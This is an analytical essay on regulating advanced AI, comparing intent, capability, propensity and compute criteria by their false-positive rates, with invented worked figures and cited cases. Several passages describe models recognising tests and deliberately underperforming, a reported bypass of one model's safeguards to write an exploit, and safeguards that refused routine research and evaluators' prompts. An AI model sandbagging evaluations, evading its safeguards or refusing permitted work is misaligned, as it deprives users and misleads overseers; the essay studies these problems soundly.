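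Britain's Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001 prohibited placing in a woman an embryo created by any means other than fertilisation. A prosecutor could prove that act without showing the doctor's purpose or waiting for a child to be born. AI has no equivalent step, since a training run meant to produce superintelligence can look the same as one meant to produce a better chatbot. The nearest substitute is the amount of compute, which the Sanders–Casar bill uses for its pause.

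Developers could also avoid the word "superintelligence" if a ban passes, and may write "automated scientist" in their business plans instead. The word could also become a common name for any AI. President Trump said in September that he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake, according to Roll Call. If companies follow him, their use of the word will be weak evidence of what they intend to build. In either case, a court would have to decide whether the abilities a developer was aiming for amounted to superintelligence, and it would need a definition to do so.

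A purpose clause would be most useful against projects that openly aim at superintelligence, and against people who fund them before training begins. It would do little about a company that makes each model slightly better than the last and never plans beyond the next release. Suppose two companies train identical models, one to build "safe superintelligence" and the other to "improve customer productivity". The clause would apply only to the first company, even if it had better safeguards.

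## How many harmless systems would each basis restrict?

A ban as broad as the Sanders–Casar list of precursor traits could cover most leading AI models, including many that would never cause serious harm. Nobody appears to have measured what share of harmless systems a rule based on intent, capability or propensity would restrict (its *false-positive rate*).

### Why the rate is unknown

To measure how many harmless systems a basis restricts, a researcher would have to know what the restricted systems would have done without the restriction. Statisticians call this the problem of *selective labels*, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it with the example of bail. A court can learn whether a defendant would return for trial or commit another crime only if the judge releases the defendant.

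Psychiatrists who predict which patients are dangerous have the same difficulty. *Right Not To Be a False Positive* (Steadman, 1980) notes that most data on the accuracy of these predictions came from patients released against psychiatrists' advice. In 1966, the US Supreme Court's decision in *Baxstrom v. Herold* provided a rare test by leading New York to move 967 patients from two high-security hospitals to ordinary ones. Few of the transfers turned out badly, which suggests that officials had overestimated the danger. To run the same test on AI, a regulator would have to release hundreds of models that it considered dangerous.

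Researchers have tried to count unnecessary restrictions in other fields. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, examined 88 health and environmental cases that critics had called false alarms. They agreed with the critics on only four, including the American response to swine flu in 1976 and the regulation of the sweetener saccharin. In about a third of the cases the risk was real, and in another third the science was still unsettled. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected to an earlier version of the study because its criteria labelled many uncertain risks as real, which could hide false positives. The study also covered only cases that critics had complained about, so even if the count is right, 4 in 88 is not the error rate for precautionary rules as a whole.

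### A worked example with invented figures

Suppose developers build 1,000 models, and 20 of them would cause severe harm if nobody restricted them. An authority can choose between three tests, whose accuracy is also invented:

- The intent test finds 10 per cent of the harmful models and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones.
- The capability test finds 95 per cent and wrongly flags 30 per cent.
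- The propensity test finds 60 per cent and wrongly flags 10 per cent.

The authority could also combine the capability and propensity tests. If the tests err independently, a rule that restricts only models flagged by both would restrict 0.95 × 0.60 = 57 per cent of the harmful models and 0.30 × 0.10 = 3 per cent of the harmless ones. A rule that restricts models flagged by at least one would restrict 1 − (0.05 × 0.40) = 98 per cent of the harmful models and 1 − (0.70 × 0.90) = 37 per cent of the harmless ones.

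| A model is restricted if it fails | Harmful models restricted (of 20) | Harmless models restricted (of 980) | Harmless models restricted per harmful one |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intent test | 2 | 10 | 4.9 |
| The capability test | 19 | 294 | 15.5 |
| The propensity test | 12 | 98 | 8.2 |
| Both capability and propensity tests | 11 | 29 | 2.6 |
| Either the capability or the propensity test | 20 | 363 | 18.5 |

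All five rules restrict more harmless models than harmful ones, because harmless models are 49 times as common. This imbalance grows as harmful models become rarer. If only 2 of the 1,000 models were harmful, the capability test would restrict about 158 harmless models for each harmful one.

With these figures, a capability test is better for clearing models, and an intent test is better for accusing developers. Before any test, 2 per cent of the models are harmful. That share falls to about 0.15 per cent (1 in 687) among models that pass the capability test, but only to 1.8 per cent among those that pass the intent test. Of the models that fail the intent test, 17 per cent are harmful, compared with 6 per cent of those that fail the capability test.

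### When a model recognises both tests

Two tests are independent if, among harmful models, failing one has no bearing on the chance of failing the other, and the same holds among harmless models. Medical researchers correct for dependence with an extra term, as in *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease in sheep:

*share that both tests catch = s₁ × s₂ + covariance*

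Here s₁ and s₂ are the shares that each test catches when used alone. The covariance is positive if the tests tend to catch, and miss, the same cases. The same correction applies to false alarms, where it could make a large difference in the AI example. A rule that required both tests to flag a model would restrict no harmless models if the tests never flagged the same one, and 98 if the capability test flagged every harmless model that the propensity test did.

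Evaluation awareness can create this kind of dependence among harmful models. A model that detects it is being tested could deliberately underperform on the capability test and behave well on the propensity test. Suppose 5 of the 20 harmful models do this and pass both, while the tests work as before on the other 15. The capability test then catches about 71 per cent of the harmful models and the propensity test 45 per cent. More than five harmful models would pass both tests, whereas an official who assumed the tests were independent would expect about three.

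Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a general reason why more testing may not solve this. If a model adopts a single strategy once it infers that it is being tested, all its results depend on that strategy, and together they cannot provide more evidence about the model's safety than the strategy itself does. A tester would need a test the model did not recognise, or evidence that did not depend on its cooperation. The argument is theoretical, and Kaur does not estimate how many models behave this way.

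### Models above the compute thresholds

The best available counts concern training compute. The research group Epoch AI identified 33 models, publicly disclosed by about mid-2025, that developers had probably trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. It estimated that two of them, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, exceeded 10^26. It thought another 22 models were below 10^25 but could not confidently rule out that they had reached it. Outsiders often have to estimate compute from benchmark scores, and Epoch AI found that such estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average.

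If a ban at 10^25 FLOP had always been in force, it would have stopped all 33 models, including GPT-4. Nobody has publicly linked any of them to a catastrophe on the scale California's law describes, so all 33 might count as false positives. But developers released most of them with safeguards, and supporters of a ban worry mainly about later models.

Forecasts of how many models the thresholds will cover are uncertain. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) projects about 10 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 in its low scenario and about 80 in its high scenario. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold within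 months and that the European Commission had not committed to updating it.

The same thresholds miss specialised models. Epoch AI found no publicly disclosed biology model above 10^25 FLOP. Its database lists 1,196 AI models used in biology and released after September 2024, some of them general-purpose. A capability test would cover the specialised models too, but if nearly all 1,196 are harmless, a test with the hypothetical 30 per cent error rate would restrict about 360 of them.

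### Restricted releases

Companies have also held back models because of the models' capabilities. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to a group of technology companies under Project Glasswing, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026). Counting all such decisions would require companies' internal records, since a company can delay a model without announcing it.

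A government restriction in June 2026 comes closer to an identifiable false positive. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners. Amazon researchers then got round Fable's safeguards and had the model identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company could not check users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

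Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. Kaur explains why such an exploit is weak evidence of danger. The value of a test depends on how much more often it elicits harmful output from dangerous models than from safe ones, so a test that succeeds against 90 per cent of both groups cannot distinguish them. Anthropic had a commercial interest in its findings, and the government may have had other concerns. But if the company's results are right, the reported exploit was a poor reason to restrict Fable but not its weaker competitors.

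### Researchers refused by safeguards

Safeguards also make mistakes about individual requests. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports a test of 61 routine research tasks and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a biological hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and supporting software, the systems refused between 7 and 74 per cent of the routine tasks and between 1 and 62 per cent of the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones.

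The refusals seemed to depend on surface wording. Routine tasks often contained words such as "pathogen", while the experts who wrote the hazardous tasks avoided obvious warning signs. Most refusals came from filters that providers apply before the model can consider the request. For GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40 per cent of routine tasks and the model refused only 4 per cent. Someone who hides a dangerous purpose can get past these filters, but the test did not measure how well the filters stop clumsier attempts.

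SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that the models best at refusing dangerous questions also refused more permitted ones, but mostly those close to dangerous knowledge. Better definitions of what is allowed could therefore reduce these mistaken refusals without making the models much less safe.

Anthropic deliberately accepted a very high false-positive rate when it launched Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the filter diverted almost all biology queries to a weaker model, so the false-positive rate for harmless ones must have been close to 100 per cent. Anthropic says the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. In August, it narrowed the filter, and the number of diverted biology requests fell by about 85 per cent in its tests. Most of the requests diverted at launch were therefore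 ones that Anthropic later decided to let Fable answer. Fable still could not help with professional drug development.

Some safeguards also obstructed the people checking the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to a weaker model. Anthropic had also restricted Fable's help with developing advanced AI models, and at first users could not see this restriction. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" but warned of more false positives while it refined the filters.

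### The cost of each mistake

An authority that wants to choose between the rules in the worked example has to decide how much worse it is to miss a harmful model than to restrict a harmless one. If that ratio is R, the total cost of a rule is:

*cost = R × harmful models missed + harmless models restricted*

With R = 100, the capability rule costs 100 × 1 + 294 = 394, while requiring both failures costs 100 × 8.6 + 29.4 = 889. The cheapest choice changes as R rises:

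| Missing a harmful model is worse than restricting a harmless one by a factor of | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|
| Less than about 3 | Restrict nothing |
| About 3 to 35 | Restrict models that fail both tests |
| About 35 to 114 | Restrict models that fail the capability test |
| About 114 to 1,500 | Restrict models that fail either test |
| More than about 1,500 | Restrict every model |

Restricting systems based on intent alone or propensity alone never gives the smallest total loss from errors. This result depends on the invented error rates, but the example shows why two people who agree on all the test results can still disagree about the rule.

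Supporters of strict rules can argue that R is very large, because nobody can undo a pandemic or recall published weights, whereas an authority can lift a mistaken restriction, as the American government did after 18 days with Fable 5. Hansen and Tickner add that the false positives they found had mainly economic costs, and that well-designed precautions can encourage innovation even if the risk turns out to be small.

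But if the possible harm is bad enough, the same reasoning would justify restricting every model, however unlikely the harm. It also assumes that wrongful restrictions do little harm and can be reversed, which is often untrue. The 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign caused some deaths. If a restriction delayed by six months a treatment that would save 1,000 lives a year, about 500 people would die because of it.

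Restricting a model with strong hacking skills can leave defenders worse off too, since they could use the same skills to find flaws in their own code. Amazon's cloud business offered Mythos Preview first to companies critical to the internet and to maintainers of open-source software, so that they could fix their code early (AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026)). xAI's 2025 framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), allows for giving a risky model to trusted parties if it would help defenders more than attackers. Selective access protects the organisations that receive it and may disadvantage smaller competitors that don't.

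The harm from a false positive also depends on what the rule requires. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that making developers register large models does little harm even if the threshold is crude, but that rules against deployment need careful cost-benefit analysis and criteria that regulators can adjust.

### Giving each basis its own job

An authority does not have to apply every test to every model. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* explains that public health programmes often begin with a test that misses few infections, then give a more specific, expensive test to the people who test positive. An AI authority could similarly use compute to select models for testing and capability to decide which ones need safeguards. It could then tighten or relax the safeguards based on propensity, and consider intent when setting the penalty for breaking the rules.

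*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) supports the first two steps, as do Koessler and colleagues. It would also let a regulator impose precautions based on compute, as long as the regulator could remove any that proved unnecessary.

Suppose a compute threshold selected 90 per cent of the harmful models in the worked example and 20 per cent of the harmless ones for capability testing. Testers would examine 214 models instead of 1,000. If the errors were independent, the capability test would flag 17 harmful and 59 harmless models, compared with 19 and 294 without the threshold. In practice, it would probably flag more than 59 harmless models, because large models tend to be more capable. The two harmful models below the threshold would not be tested.

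The filter may miss more models as developers rely on improvements made after training. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a model that uses more computation on each answer might need only 10^24 FLOP of training for a capability that would otherwise take 10^26. Its training compute would then be below both the EU and the American state thresholds.

Propensity is harder to use as a reason for leniency. Of the 313 models that fail the capability test in the worked example, about 272 would pass the propensity test. Exempting them would free 265 harmless models but also about 8 harmful ones. Of the exempted models, 2.8 per cent would be harmful, a higher share than the 2 per cent among untested models. A good propensity result might therefore justify wider access with close monitoring, but not the removal of all restrictions.

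A bad result is more useful. About 28 per cent of the models that fail both tests are harmful, so an authority would have good reason to treat them more strictly. Among models that fail only the propensity test, less than 1 per cent are harmful. Tightening the rules for these less capable models would restrict 69 harmless models and, on average, fewer than one harmful one.

Intent fits best at the penalty stage because the authority no longer has to use it to predict harm. The authority can investigate a specific violation, obtain the developer's records and judge whether the developer acted deliberately, recklessly or carelessly. The intent test misses most dangerous models, but this matters much less here because the capability rules still apply to well-meaning developers.

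A rule can also distinguish between users. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that capability thresholds give a lot of guidance on developers' duties but little on who may use the resulting ability, and proposes access tiers based on the same capability tests. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes that research institutions vouch for biologists who need sensitive tools, with monitoring and penalties for misuse. This could spare many legitimate researchers from refusals, though scientists without a recognised institution might still be denied access.

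### Safety cases and open weights

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes several kinds of argument that a developer can rely on as its systems become more capable.

The simplest safety argument is inability, meaning that the system could not cause the harm even if someone wanted it to. A developer can support this argument with capability tests, and it also holds if the system is stolen or misused. It fails once the system acquires the dangerous skill. The developer can then argue that safeguards such as monitoring, access limits and filters would prevent the harm even if the system or a user attempted it. Testers can check this by trying to defeat the safeguards.

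If the system might also defeat its safeguards, the developer has to argue that it is trustworthy, meaning that it would not cause the harm even though it could. This argument depends on propensity and is the hardest to support, because the system may recognise the tests and its worst behaviour may be very rare. Kaur compares a dangerous model with one that causes harm half as often, and calculates that if the dangerous model's harm rate is below about 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 independent trials without harm cannot halve the odds that the tested model is the dangerous one.

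These arguments can overlap. A developer may have moderate evidence both that a model lacks a skill and that its monitors would catch an attempt. Adding a third argument helps less if all three depend on the model behaving honestly in tests. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), it is still an open question whether safety cases suit a technology that changes as fast as AI.

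As with the software-repair agent, publishing a model's weights undermines both its safeguards and its good behaviour. The developer can then argue only that the model is unable to cause harm, and has to show that this would still be true after further training. Some developers leave virology data out of training, but Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) notes that others can add it later if it is still online. They could likewise retrain Kimi K3.1 Pro on the missing hacking material.

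An exemption based on propensity would therefore free more dangerous models than the test results suggest. In the worked example, it frees about 265 harmless models and 8 harmful ones. If developers published the weights of 100 of those harmless models and attackers retrained five of them to cause severe harm, the number of harmful models among those exempted would rise from about 8 to 13, even though the propensity test had correctly classified all five as harmless.
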